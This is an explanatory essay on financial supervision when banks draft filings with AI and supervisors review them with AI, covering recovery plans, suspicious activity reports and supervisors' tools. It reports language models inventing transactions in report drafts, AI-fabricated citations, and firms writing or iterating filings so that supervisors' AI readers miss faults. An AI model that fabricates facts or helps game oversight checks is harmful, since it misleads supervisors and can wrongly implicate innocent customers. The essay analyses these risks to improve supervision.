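# Financial supervision when both regulated firms and regulators use AI

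## How supervision through filings works, and the argument that AI undermines it

Financial supervision is a public authority's continuing oversight of individual firms, as distinct from writing the rules. A supervisor, such as a central bank or a securities commission, asks a firm for information, checks it, questions managers, sends inspectors and orders changes where something is wrong. Much of the information arrives as filings, which are documents or data sets that a firm must submit to its supervisor or publish under regulation, such as a quarterly table of loans, an annual report or a plan for surviving a crisis.

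Firms and supervisors have long used software to handle filings. Regtech is technology that firms use to comply with regulation, including preparing filings. Suptech is technology that supervisors use in their own work, including reviewing filings. Language models are a newer addition. They are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write, summarise and assess documents. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) surveyed 42 financial authorities and found that supervisors were already using public tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot for basic document work. Such tools run on foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that many organisations use to build their own tools. A bank and its supervisor can therefore rely on the same model without having discussed it.

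### One filing, from the bank's data to the supervisor's orders

A bank's recovery plan is a good example of a filing because it is long, mostly prose and hard to check. It describes how the bank would save itself if its finances deteriorated severely, for example by selling a subsidiary, raising capital or pledging assets for cash. The EU's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive (2014) requires banks to maintain such a plan, update it at least once a year, and assume in it that they will receive no extraordinary public support. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, receives around 110 of these plans.

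The work starts with the bank's own data. Staff need figures on capital, liquidity, profits and risk, a map of which legal entity runs which business, and a list of what the parts of the group owe one another. They also choose indicators, such as a capital ratio, and set the levels at which managers must decide whether to act. The European Commission's detailed regulation on these plans, in its chapter *Common provisions and recovery plans*, also requires the bank to explain how it would get reliable figures quickly in a crisis. Checking the data carefully at this stage should catch wrong or outdated numbers before anyone bases an argument on them.

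When drafting the plan, the bank uses its figures to make a case for how it would recover. For each recovery option, it must estimate the effect on its capital and liquidity, state its assumptions, such as whether anyone would buy the assets, and list possible obstacles. It then works out its overall recovery capacity from all the options together, meaning how far it could recover from a range of severe scenarios. A drafter who does this honestly will find the options that would fail in practice, such as selling a subsidiary nobody would buy in a panic or using cash that a foreign legal restriction would trap abroad.

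The plan then goes through internal sign-off. The bank must describe the role of the people who prepared each section and name one person with overall responsibility for keeping the plan up to date. Its management body, in practice the board, must assess and approve the plan before the bank submits it. The bank must also state whether internal audit, an external auditor or the risk committee reviewed the plan, but this does not require any of them to do so. Sign-off should catch the drafters' mistakes and unrealistic assumptions, and it makes it harder for the people responsible for the plan to claim later that they didn't know what it said.

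After a bank submits its plan, the supervisor validates it. Staff check that the plan covers every required item, reflects changes in the bank since the last version, and includes scenarios that span an appropriate range of stress. These checks catch gaps. For example, the ECB found that some banks had left out indicators from the minimum list set by the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common banking standards.

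The supervisor has six months from submission to review the plan's substance. It must judge whether the plan is reasonably likely to restore the bank's health, and whether the bank could carry it out quickly without serious harm to the rest of the financial system. The EU directive extends that test to scenarios in which other banks activate their plans in the same period. Only someone who sees all the plans can find conflicts between them. For example, if ten banks all intend to sell the same kind of bond, each plan may look sound on its own, but all ten may fail if the banks carry them out at the same time.

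If the supervisor finds material deficiencies, the bank has two months, or three with permission, to submit a revised plan. If the revision falls short, the supervisor can direct specific changes to the text. If no change to the text would be enough, it can order the bank to cut its risks, prepare to raise capital, or change its funding, strategy or governance. Supervisors follow up to check that banks have kept their promises, but even then they rely partly on the bank's word. Under reforms described in the ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025), supervisors still examine the evidence that a bank has fixed a serious finding, but since July 2025 banks have self-certified their fixes for minor ones. Banks keep the proof for five years, and supervisors check samples of it.

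### Three kinds of review

The supervisor's part of this process combines three different jobs, and an AI system that is good at one may be poor at another.

Supervisors check that a filing is complete and consistent, meaning that every required item is there and the figures agree with one another. These questions mostly have definite answers, so ordinary software with fixed validation rules can do much of the checking, and the bank corrects any errors by resubmitting. In the ECB's regular data reporting, banks resubmit so many trivial corrections that the ECB wants thresholds below which they don't have to resubmit.

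Supervisors rank firms to decide where to spend their time. The ECB now does a core assessment of every bank each year and picks further topics according to the bank's risks, instead of assessing every risk annually. The ECB's *Benchmarking for better recovery plans* describes comparing the recovery plans of all significant banks, partly to see which need the most work. One authority in Prenio's survey built a tool that reads auditors' reports on payment firms and sorts the contents by level of compliance. The reports arrive as scans, slides or tables in no consistent format. Supervisors use the tool's output to choose which firms to examine. A ranking doesn't determine whether a firm is compliant, but errors in it still matter, because supervisors don't look closely at a firm wrongly placed at the bottom and so have no occasion to discover the mistake.

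Judging whether a document meets the rules is harder, at least when the rules use words like "reasonably likely". Two competent supervisors can read the same plan and disagree about whether the bank could sell its insurance arm within six months. A mistaken approval also leaves a record that the authority reviewed the plan and found it adequate.

A single tool can do parts of all three jobs. Prenio describes one that an authority was developing for recovery plans. It checks that specific elements are present, classifies them against set criteria, gives a rationale, and flags aspects that need further review. Supervisors receive the results as an Excel file and make the final evaluation themselves. Readers therefore don't learn much from hearing that an authority "uses AI to review filings" unless they also know which job the AI does and what happens to its output.

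### Why supervisors depend on the firm's own account

Supervisors can inspect a bank on site instead of relying on its filings. The ECB does both, and values inspections because they let it verify a bank's controls independently. But demand for inspections has historically exceeded the capacity of its own staff, and national authorities supply around 85% of the inspectors. Even a good team that spends some weeks inside a bank will know less about it than the people who run it. For most questions, it is usually more practical to ask the bank.

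The bank has an incentive to look safe because a plan that fails review can cost it money. The supervisor may end up ordering it to shed profitable risks. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the supervisor (the principal) wants the bank (the agent) to act in a certain way, but their interests differ and the bank knows more. The ECB's *Report on recovery plans* (2018), which followed three rounds of assessment, observed that banks tend to overstate their overall recovery capacity. This can happen in good faith, for example when a drafter assumes ordinary prices for an emergency sale.

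Events seldom correct it either, because most banks never have to use their plans. The nearest substitute is a dry run, in which the bank rehearses part of the plan. The EBA's *Report on recovery plans dry runs* (2026) examined the submissions of 16 cross-border banking groups. Two-thirds of the groups had held a dry run at some point, but none had tested every component of its plan in a single exercise. EU rules on recovery planning do not explicitly require dry runs. Those that banks held mainly to please supervisors tended to become compliance exercises that yielded little.

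A faulty plan can therefore stay on file for years, treated as sound. That makes it very difficult to know a check's miss rate, the share of faulty filings that it passes as sound, because the supervisor can count only the faults it has found.

### The argument

Now put machines at both ends. The case that oversight then breaks down has four premises:

1. Firms prepare filings by machine, and supervisors review them by machine.
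2. The two machines fail on the same cases.
3. Firms can tune their filings to pass.
4. Human reviewers do not catch what is left.

Therefore, the argument concludes, supervision stops working.

The main academic source of these worries is the work of Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, who write about financial stability in general, of which filings are only a part. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) warned that authorities that depend on the same AI engine as the industry may see the resulting weaknesses only after a crisis. Their 2025 article for the Systemic Risk Centre links this to the principal–agent problem: the supervisor must control a bank that must in turn control its AI, and penalties do not deter an algorithm. Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*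 (2026) cover both the blind spot that supervisors and firms share and the use of AI to optimise against the rulebook.

Both nonetheless want authorities to build AI into their core work quickly. They think AI generally helps with routine oversight of single firms, where data are plentiful and the rules are stable, but they distrust it in rare crises, where data are scarce and the rules change. A recovery plan doesn't fit neatly into either category because it is a routine document about a rare event. Danielsson also writes in his slides that supervision remains largely human-centred, with people analysing reports that machines wrote, which counts against the first premise as it stands.

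A weaker conclusion than "supervision stops working" is that supervision catches less than its records suggest. In this version, supervisors still find faults and banks still fix them, but more of the plans that supervisors have checked and closed contain serious faults than the authority believes.

The weak conclusion rests on three fairly modest assumptions. Machines must review some of the filings that matter, shared failures or tuning must occur, and human reviewers must miss some of the errors that the machines miss. If the reviewers caught all of those errors, the records would be right.

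The strong conclusion requires much more to be true. Machine review would have to decide the outcome of most important filings, whereas at present it mostly assists. In early 2025, staff at only one authority in Prenio's survey needed a generative AI tool to complete a supervisory process. Adoption has progressed since then, but only two in ten regulators described theirs as advanced in a 2026 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reported in The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. The failures would also have to be common and serious, and human reviewers would have to miss nearly all of them. The argument also needs a fifth premise, missing from the list, that supervisors have no other way of finding things out. Supervisors can still inspect a firm after a machine misreads its plan, so anyone who defends the strong conclusion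 has to explain why inspections would fail as well.

Gaming could undermine supervision even without shared failures, which get most of the attention. Gaming means changing a filing or a business so that it scores well on the check without becoming sounder. Suppose a supervisor's machine reader (an AI tool that extracts, ranks or assesses what is in a filing) passes 10% of faulty plans, and its errors are independent of those of the bank's drafting system. A bank that submits a faulty plan without testing it first has a 10% chance of getting it through. If the bank instead tries 20 drafts on a copy of the reader, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the probability that it finds at least one it can submit successfully is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The true figure would be lower because real drafts of the same plan would resemble one another, and a bank may have no copy of the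 reader to practise on. Still, the 10% rate applies to plans that nobody has selected for passing, so it is a poor guide to how the reader would perform against gaming. Buying the reader from a vendor the banks don't use would help against shared failures, but it would not stop a bank that has worked out how to get a faulty plan past the reader.

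## Filings prepared by machine

The claim that firms now prepare their filings by machine can mean several things. Software can fill in a numerical return by copying figures from the bank's ledgers into a template according to fixed rules. If a rule is wrong, the same error recurs every quarter until someone notices it. A language model can draft text from data, notes and last year's document, which a person then edits. Its mistakes are less regular and are written in fluent prose. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as databases. In principle, it could gather the data, write the filing and submit it without anyone reading it.

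Most public evidence is about drafting. Slack-Jorgensen (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the chipmaker ON Semiconductor and the computer company Hewlett Packard Enterprise use AI to write first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings. Their executives now edit entire sections they used to write. ON Semiconductor's finance chief described the request to the AI as "Write the whole section for me".

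Surveys show that most firms have easy access to the tools. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* surveyed 352 financial firms about their use of AI. Among the firms furthest along in adopting it, 63% had at least a pilot in regulatory compliance, compared with 34% of the others. Of all the firms, 52% were at least piloting agents somewhere in the business. These figures don't measure how many filings AI wrote, because compliance includes much other work, such as keeping up with new rules. More than half of the firms were also fintechs, which tend to adopt AI early.

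### From an alert to a suspicious activity report

A bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it suspects money laundering. In the US, the report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and in the UK to a unit of the National Crime Agency. The bank's usual supervisor is a separate body, which inspects how well the bank reports. The SAR is a useful example because it combines form fields with free prose and several developers have described how they automate it.

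A filing begins with an alert from monitoring software, which scores accounts and flags the unusual ones for an analyst. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system that looks for money mules, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. Early versions showed analysts a score and a chart of how much each input had contributed to it, which they found slow to interpret. The developers then had a language model turn the numbers into a short explanation, and analysts reported that they could form a first hypothesis faster. The analyst therefore reads a machine-written description of the customer before anyone has decided to file a report, and a mistake in that description can shape the rest of the analyst's work.

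*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents share the work of preparing a filing. Software first organises the transaction records, account details and risk signals, and a privacy filter masks sensitive details before they go to an outside model. Classifiers then estimate which crimes the case might involve, and a planning agent launches specialist agents for those crimes. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists. False statements can enter at each of these steps. The data may omit an account, a wrong estimate of the crime may lead the agents to look for the wrong evidence, and a news story may concern somebody else with the same name.

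A language model then writes the narrative. Before building their system, Naik and colleagues tried giving raw case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent in simple cases, but in cases with several suspects and long transaction histories they contained invented interactions and transactions, even though the instructions forbade adding information. Investigators took so long to check the drafts that they saved no time overall. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how often today's models make such mistakes, but they do show what the mistakes look like. Suppose a draft states that the customer could not explain the transfers, when nobody at the bank had asked. Every date and amount could be right, so checking them against the ledger would not expose the false statement.

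In Naik and colleagues' system, another agent checks the draft against the case data and the specialist agents' findings. The check should catch a wrong amount or an omitted risk. It is much less likely to catch a mistake already in the data or the findings, because the draft would match them.

A human investigator edits and approves the system's drafts. Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5, averaging 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency gains. Naik and colleagues convert these ratings into percentages and conclude that the drafts are 70% complete and save around 61% of investigators' time. This conclusion is mistaken, or at least very generous, because 3.06 out of 5 is a middling opinion and nobody timed the work.

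Finally, the bank submits the report. In the UK, the National Crime Agency's *Submitting a SAR* (2025) asks filers to check that the content is accurate, limits the reason for suspicion to 8,000 characters, and requires the suspicion to be the filer's own. The online form doesn't accept attachments, so the records that could expose a false sentence stay at the bank unless an investigator asks for them. The agency can't give feedback on individual reports, so a bank whose drafting tool keeps making the same mistake might not hear about it for a long time.

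### Why a bank might still be right to automate

Reports written by people, which are the fair comparison, also have serious problems. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes manual drafting as slow, subjective and inconsistent, and credits earlier language software with standardising wording and reducing duplication. Investigators gather material from spreadsheets, case files and outside databases, and can miss or miscopy something at each step. Naik and colleagues cite a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing one report take between 25 and 315 minutes. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* notes that a suspicious activity report must be accurate and complete to be useful, and that the volume of data makes this difficult.

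Consistent formatting matters because the National Crime Agency receives over 850,000 SARs a year, and police find the relevant ones by searching a database. If a bank writes an account number in the narrative and leaves the proper field empty, the report may not appear when an officer searches for that account. Software can prevent this, as well as typing errors, by copying the number from the bank's own system into the right field, which doesn't require a language model.

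Machine preparation can also leave a record of sources. *SCAFDS* (2026) proposes a design that ties every assertion in the report to a number. The report may call a transaction suspicious only if that transaction contributed more than a set amount to the detection model's score, and a similar rule covers statements about the customer's links to others. A reviewer could then look up the basis for any sentence, which most human-written reports don't allow.

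However, the number only shows why the detection model gave a high score. If the model is wrong about the customer, every sentence can pass the test and the report will still accuse an innocent person. *Using AI to Generate SAR Narratives*, which Zhang wrote for Hummingbird, a company that sells a tool for this, reports that generating a narrative was relatively easy and making it accurate and verifiable was far harder. The case for automation is therefore strongest for names, dates and amounts, and weaker for the sentences that explain why the bank is suspicious.

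### How much of the text AI writes

There seems to be no published estimate of how many suspicious activity reports language models have drafted. Outside researchers could hardly produce one, because the reports are confidential. The authorities that hold them could run a detector for AI-generated text on their own databases.

Listed companies rarely explain how they wrote their filings. US rules don't specifically require them to say whether AI helped to compile their financial reports, according to the Controllers Council, an association for finance managers. Turner's *New Research Warns Against AI Use in Corporate Reporting* describes a British study of every annual report published between 2020 and 2024 by companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large London-listed companies. None of the reports mentioned using generative AI in the reporting process, yet most of the 40 companies that took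 part in the study were looking into it, from casual chatbot use to planned projects. Counting disclosures would understate AI use, so researchers use software that tries to detect AI-written text.

The largest study of this kind used corporate press releases, which are close to filings. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 537,413 of them from January 2022 to September 2024. Its statistical method estimates the share of AI text in a whole collection instead of judging each document separately. It attributed 2–3% of the text to AI even before ChatGPT came out, which gives an idea of its false-positive rate. By September 2024, the estimate had reached 23.8% on the distribution service Newswire and about 16% on its counterpart PRNewswire.

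Liang and colleagues also examined 687,241 consumer complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The estimated share of AI-written text rose from a false-positive baseline of 1.5% to 17.7% by August 2024. Complaints aren't filings, since consumers write them, but they show that at least one financial regulator was already receiving a lot of machine-written text by then.

Detectors have found far less AI text in financial analysts' reports than in press releases. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) applied a commercial detector, Pangram, to 32,516 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024 and found AI text in 105 of them, or 0.3%. The researchers put avoiding false positives ahead of finding every case, so the true figure is probably higher, but they would need to have missed an enormous number of cases for analysts to match press releases. One plausible explanation is that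 people are slower to let AI write for them when their name and reputation depend on the result. If so, filings, which also carry legal risk, should have lagged behind press releases too, and apparently they did. In US company filings up to 2024, detectors found AI text in all the main narrative sections, but it made up only a few percent of new writing.

*When AI writes risk*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, covers more than 5 million sentences in US companies' risk disclosures between 2019 and 2024. It reports a 38% rise in AI-generated sentences after ChatGPT's launch but doesn't describe the detector used or its error rate. The increase is relative, so it doesn't mean that AI wrote 38% of the sentences. Hardly any company could have used such tools before the launch, so most of the sentences flagged before then were presumably written by people and misclassified. If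 the detector flagged 3% of sentences before the launch, for example, a 38% rise would bring that to about 4.1%, and AI would have written only around 1% of the text.

Some evidence suggests that detectors pick up more than a change in business writing style. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found that after the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, AI-like text increased in managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls, but not in their answers to questions. If managers had started to talk more like chatbots, their answers would probably have changed too.

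These measurements all stop in 2024, and both the models and how people use them have changed a great deal since. Liang and colleagues found that growth levelled off from late 2023, but they warn that text from better models may just be harder to detect. Some firms use AI to draft filings, and probably many more do now than in 2024, but nobody has shown that most filings are drafted this way. There is less evidence still that agents prepare filings from start to finish, since even Naik and colleagues' multi-agent system passes its draft to a person.

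### When AI errors reach an official reader

The best-known cases of false citations in documents prepared with AI come from outside financial supervision. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because their brief in *Mata v. Avianca* cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. Deloitte had prepared the report partly with AI, and it cited works that don't exist.

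In both cases the errors came to light because someone tried to look up a citation and couldn't find it. A made-up court case is among the easiest AI errors to prove. An invented conversation in a SAR is much harder to prove, because the person most likely to recognise it as false is the customer, and the law forbids the bank to tip the customer off. An exaggerated claim in a recovery plan is also hard to prove, because it may concern an asset sale that never takes place. So a shortage of known cases among financial filings would be weak evidence that such errors are rare.

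### What supervisors lose when writing is cheap

Until recently, a clear and detailed filing was some evidence of a well-run firm. To write a good account of how it would sell a subsidiary in a crisis, a bank needed people who understood the subsidiary and had time to write. A careless bank could hire good writers, but that cost money too. Now it can get a polished document for almost nothing, so the supervisor can infer much less from polish. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies go further and draft filings so that AI readers are more likely to miss bad news.

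If a model writes a plausible draft of the plan first, the bank's staff may also miss problems they would have noticed while writing it themselves, such as a sale that wouldn't work.

Esade's findings suggest that using AI to write filings makes them less informative. Risk disclosures with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive over time and less specific to the company. After their release, trading volumes were lower and prices reacted more weakly, as if investors had learned less. This is only a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, because a company with nothing new to say has the least reason to write its own risk section. Under either explanation, smooth and generic text is a reason for a supervisor to ask the firm more questions.

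Cost also used to limit the number of filings, and investment writing gives a rough idea of what happens when it falls. On Seeking Alpha, a website where investors publish their own analysis, authors who adopted AI tools published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, according to research that the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes. Banks don't file SARs to attract readers, but they have their own reason to file too many.

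The economist Előd Takáts worked out that reason in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), long before language models. The paper models a government, a bank and a single transaction, which is money laundering with probability α. The bank can monitor the transaction at a cost *m*, which gives it a signal that is correct with probability δ. It can then file a report at a cost *c*. The government sees only whether a report arrived, and decides how hard to investigate. If it prosecutes laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine *F*. The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

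Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal for detecting it is correct 90% of the time. Out of 10,000 transactions, the signal flags 90 of the 100 criminal ones and 990 of the 9,900 innocent ones. If the bank reports only the flagged transactions, 90 out of 1,080 reports, or 8.3%, concern real laundering. If it reports every transaction, the share falls to 1%, and the government learns nothing new from the reports.

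A bank deciding whether to report an unflagged transaction compares the cost of a report with the expected fine for staying silent. The expected fine is β₀ × *I₀* × *F*. Here β₀ is the probability that an unflagged transaction is laundering after all (10 in 8,920 in the example, or about 0.11%), and *I₀* is the probability that the government uncovers laundering that nobody reported. The bank therefore starts to report everything once

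*F* > *c* / (β₀ × *I₀*).

In the model, this is worse than having no monitoring, because the government prosecutes no more laundering than it would without any reports, and the bank has still paid for the monitoring and paperwork.

AI matters here because it lowers *c*. The fine at which the bank begins to report everything is proportional to the cost of a report, so if drafting becomes 90% cheaper, that threshold also falls by 90%. A fine that used to be reasonable could then set off a flood of reports. The government could reduce the fine in response, but if it goes too low, the bank will stop monitoring. Takáts shows that a fine that avoids both problems exists only if

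*m* ≤ *c* × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ).

With the numbers above, fines can work only if monitoring a transaction costs at most about 7.9 times as much as filing a report. Suppose monitoring costs a bank twice as much as filing. If AI makes only reports ten times cheaper, the ratio rises to 20 and no fine works any more. If AI makes monitoring ten times cheaper too, the ratio stays at 2. Better detection also helps, since a signal that is correct 95% of the time would raise the limit to about 17.8. AI therefore makes crying wolf worse when it improves drafting faster than monitoring, so the main concern is a bank that buys a drafting tool but keeps its old detection system.

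As evidence for the model, Takáts points out that US fines and reports had both increased while money laundering prosecutions fell, although other things could explain this. Results from Italy are more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. Those banks may have been monitoring too little, in which case Takáts's model also predicts that pressure would help. The study doesn't test what happens when reports take less work to write.

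The model's assumption that the government learns only whether a report exists is also too strict. Real SARs contain a narrative, which software could use to separate strong suspicions from weak ones, even among 850,000 reports. But if drafting tools describe every hunch in the same confident prose, the software will have little basis for telling them apart, and the model's pessimistic assumption will be closer to the truth.

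US officials already worry about the volume of reports. When FinCEN clarified its reporting rules in 2025, a senior Treasury official warned against "overwhelming the system with noise", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*. Under the clarification, banks needn't manually review a customer after filing a SAR to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. Takáts proposed a blunter remedy, a fee for each report, which would restore some of the cost that AI removes. The fee would have to be low enough that banks still report the suspicions they take seriously.

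## Machine review at central banks and bank supervisors

If AI lets banks write long documents with little effort, supervisors have an obvious reason to read them by machine. The first premise of the argument requires that they do. The most detailed evidence comes from Prenio's survey for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that helps supervisors learn from one another. The survey ran from January to March 2025 and asked about generative AI, meaning systems such as language models that produce new text or other content. Of the 42 authorities that replied, 32 were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI tools for supervision, but only 12 were already using them. Most of those 12 let supervisors decide whether to use the tools, though at one authority staff needed such a tool to complete a process.

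Even these modest figures probably overstate adoption among supervisors as a whole. The respondents belonged to an informal network that the institute set up in 2018 for authorities to share experience with suptech, and authorities with no interest in suptech had little reason to join.

In early 2025, most of the tools in use did basic document work, such as drafting inspection reports and letters to banks, or summarising and translating what banks had sent. Tools that answer supervisors' questions about regulation were mostly in development or under trial. Many of these used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the authority's own documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to answer from. Few authorities regularly used document-review tools, which compare a filing with the rule that applies to it and propose an assessment.

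### What the document-review tools do

The recovery-plan tool in Prenio's survey reviews plans that each bank organises in its own way. In some countries, human assessors already work from a standard template, and Prenio notes that it can guide the AI as well. The template can break the vague question of whether a plan is credible into narrower ones, such as whether the plan names the person who decides to activate it. The supervisor receives the tool's answers and flags and makes the final evaluation.

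A language model can probably answer most of the narrow questions well. But a plan can contain everything on the template and still depend on a sale that would never happen, and spotting this takes knowledge of the market that the plan doesn't contain. Supervisors still have to make that harder judgment, but using the tool leaves them somewhat less prepared for it. They would come across the doubtful sale if they read the whole plan to fill in the template, but they may read only the flagged passages if they start from the tool's spreadsheet.

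The tool for payment firms processes reports that the firms' external auditors write every year. Software extracts the text, and a language model summarises it by topic and grades the firm's compliance. Supervisors use a dashboard of the results to choose firms for both examination and enforcement action.

These grades are several steps removed from the firm. The auditor may have missed something, the software may have dropped a row from a scanned table, or the model may have misread a sentence like "no exceptions other than those in the appendix". A supervisor who sees only the dashboard can't tell whether any of this has happened. Mistakes that make a firm look worse are easier to catch, because a firm that faces enforcement action over a misread table will object, while a firm with an undeservedly good grade has no reason to complain.

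Another authority was developing a tool to analyse the minutes of board meetings. Supervisors read minutes to judge how well a board works, since a board that never challenges its chief executive is a familiar warning sign. The tool estimates how far each director dominates the discussion, maps the topics and the range of opinions on them, and assesses the bank's reputational risk. It can also compare successive meetings to show whether a director has become more or less engaged. The supervisor still has to judge whether the board governs the bank effectively. The main obstacle at the time of the survey was keeping such sensitive material secure.

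The larger problem may be that minutes are a selective record. A company secretary writes them, directors approve them, and many boards record what they decided without saying who argued for it. The tool's measure of dominance therefore partly reflects how the secretary writes. If the bank produces its minutes by having a language model summarise a recording, the measure depends on what that model includes in the summary. Changes over time should be more informative than the level in any one year, unless the bank changes its secretary or its software.

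One authority had also built a trial version of an assistant for on-site inspections. It extracts relevant information from the mass of documents that a bank hands over, including scans and embedded files, compares documents with one another and looks for trends over time. It lists its references and explains why each one matters. Inspectors choose which documents to assess and decide what counts as a finding. This case is more encouraging for supervision than the others because much of what inspectors collect is material the bank produced for its own use, which is harder to polish for the supervisor than a recovery plan. Prenio also mentions tools that check a filing against outside information, for example to see whether a financial statement omits something publicly known. Such a tool could catch a fault even in a filing that reads perfectly.

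Prenio gives no error rate for any of these tools, although inaccurate output was one of the two difficulties authorities mentioned most often in integrating generative AI into their work. The other was getting supervisors to accept the technology. Some authorities, though, also expected generative AI to give them more accurate information. Prenio suggests that authorities may worry less about invented facts when a tool is only an optional reference.

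An optional tool can still have a lot of influence. Suppose an inspector has two weeks to review 3,000 pages in a language she reads slowly. No rule requires her to use the machine's summary, but she will largely rely on it to choose which pages to open. The finding that only one authority required the use of its tool therefore shows that machines rarely had a formal role in early 2025, but it is much weaker evidence of how much they affected what supervisors noticed.

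### Tools at the ECB and the Bank of England

The ECB started early, and by around 2023 it had developed 14 applications and platforms with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and national authorities, according to PostTrade 360's *Harnessing AI to make better human supervisors*. Two of its tools, Heimdall and Athena, do work close to reviewing filings.

When a bank wants to appoint a board member, the supervisor must assess whether the candidate is fit and proper for the job. Heimdall helps the ECB with these assessments, which made up 48.8% (about 1,240) of the 2,549 supervisory decisions in its annual report for 2025, more than any other kind. *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision* (Hoppe, 2025) explains how the tool works. The bank submits a questionnaire about the candidate, and Heimdall translates it into English and flags possible problems according to a set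 of criteria. Specialists at the ECB and the national authority then assess the candidate, and they can search past cases for comparison.

Heimdall's translations matter as much as its flags. If the English version of a questionnaire has a court dismissing a case against the candidate when the court only suspended it, the candidate's record looks cleaner to the assessor than it is. The involvement of national authorities is a useful safeguard because their staff can usually read the original.

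Athena deals with longer documents. During an inspection, a bank sends many files, often in its national language. Athena translates them, and the inspector selects the relevant ones and enters a list of questions. Athena answers the questions with generative AI and gives the exact source of each piece of information. The ECB upgraded Athena with large language models in 2025 and has also introduced AI assistants for querying data and reviewing documents. In an interview in February 2026, the ECB said it wanted to use AI more to automate the analysis of "large and repetitive documents". Recovery plans fit that description, since much of the text stays the same from year to year.

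Exact sources make invented answers easier to catch, because an inspector can open the cited page and see that it doesn't support the claim, but they don't reveal omissions. If Athena answers a question about a bank's property loans from two documents and overlooks a worrying memo in another, both citations will be correct. The inspector would have to read the other files to discover the problem, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

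The Bank of England seems to use AI mainly to find information. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the Bank has language-model tools for extracting and querying data in supervision, and is using AI to improve forecasts of GDP and financial distress. Staff also have off-the-shelf assistants for summaries, notes and code. JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the Bank planned to expand its internal use of AI during 2026. Extracting a figure from a filing is a much smaller step than judging whether the filing is sound, but a supervisor who relies on a wrong figure may still misjudge the filing.

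Public accounts of these tools give better evidence on speed than on accuracy. Hoppe reports that the average fit and proper assessment took 97 days in 2024, down from 109 in 2023, and credits Heimdall with part of the improvement. He doesn't report how many problems Heimdall missed. In the speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, Machado (2025), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, argues that AI's main benefit has been better supervision rather than time saved. He may well be right, but he offers no measurement of the improvement in quality.

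The ECB could readily produce one, because Heimdall comes with a repository of past assessments. It could run the tool on old questionnaires and compare its flags with what the specialists concluded. The informative figure would be how many candidates with serious problems the tool fails to flag. Overall accuracy could mislead. If 3% of 1,240 candidates, or 37 people, had a serious problem, a tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 97% of candidates but useless. Even the count of missed candidates would be incomplete, because it would leave out any problems that the specialists missed too.

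Machado warns that banks increasingly use AI to draft what they send to supervisors, who increasingly use AI to review it, so machines could end up reviewing one another's work while the real risks stay hidden. He calls this a cliché but treats it as a real problem. In response, the ECB samples raw data, compares a bank's narrative with independent indicators, and questions anything that looks too neat. The first two checks would work however well the documents were written. The third will become less useful as more banks draft with AI, because a neat plan will no longer stand out.

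He also expects AI to make supervision more consistent, because supervisors who ask the same question of the same data should get similar answers. This would benefit banks, which reasonably dislike being treated differently from rivals in other countries. But errors become more consistent too. The ECB wants to spread tools that work well in one team to all the others. When 20 teams read recovery plans in their own ways, one team may notice a weakness that another overlooks and can tell the others, but all 20 may overlook it if they rely on the same assistant.

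### How far adoption has come

Two surveys of supervisors' AI use produced very different figures because they covered different groups and measured different things. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three-quarters of authorities use AI for supervision. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey (April 2026) found that 20% of regulators had reached an advanced stage of adoption.

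| Survey | When | Who replied | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenio | January–March 2025 | 42 authorities in a suptech network | Generative AI for supervision | 29% using it; 76% using it, developing it or experimenting |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | October 2025–January 2026 | 130 regulators and central banks | AI of any kind, anywhere in the organisation | 20% advanced; just over half at least piloting |
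| Central Banking | 2026 benchmark | 35 institutions | AI tools for supervision | 74% using them |

Whether regulators appear to have embraced AI or barely started using it depends on the level of adoption being counted. In the Cambridge survey, 92% of regulators were at least exploring AI, just over half were at least piloting it, and only two of the 130 described it as transforming their organisation.

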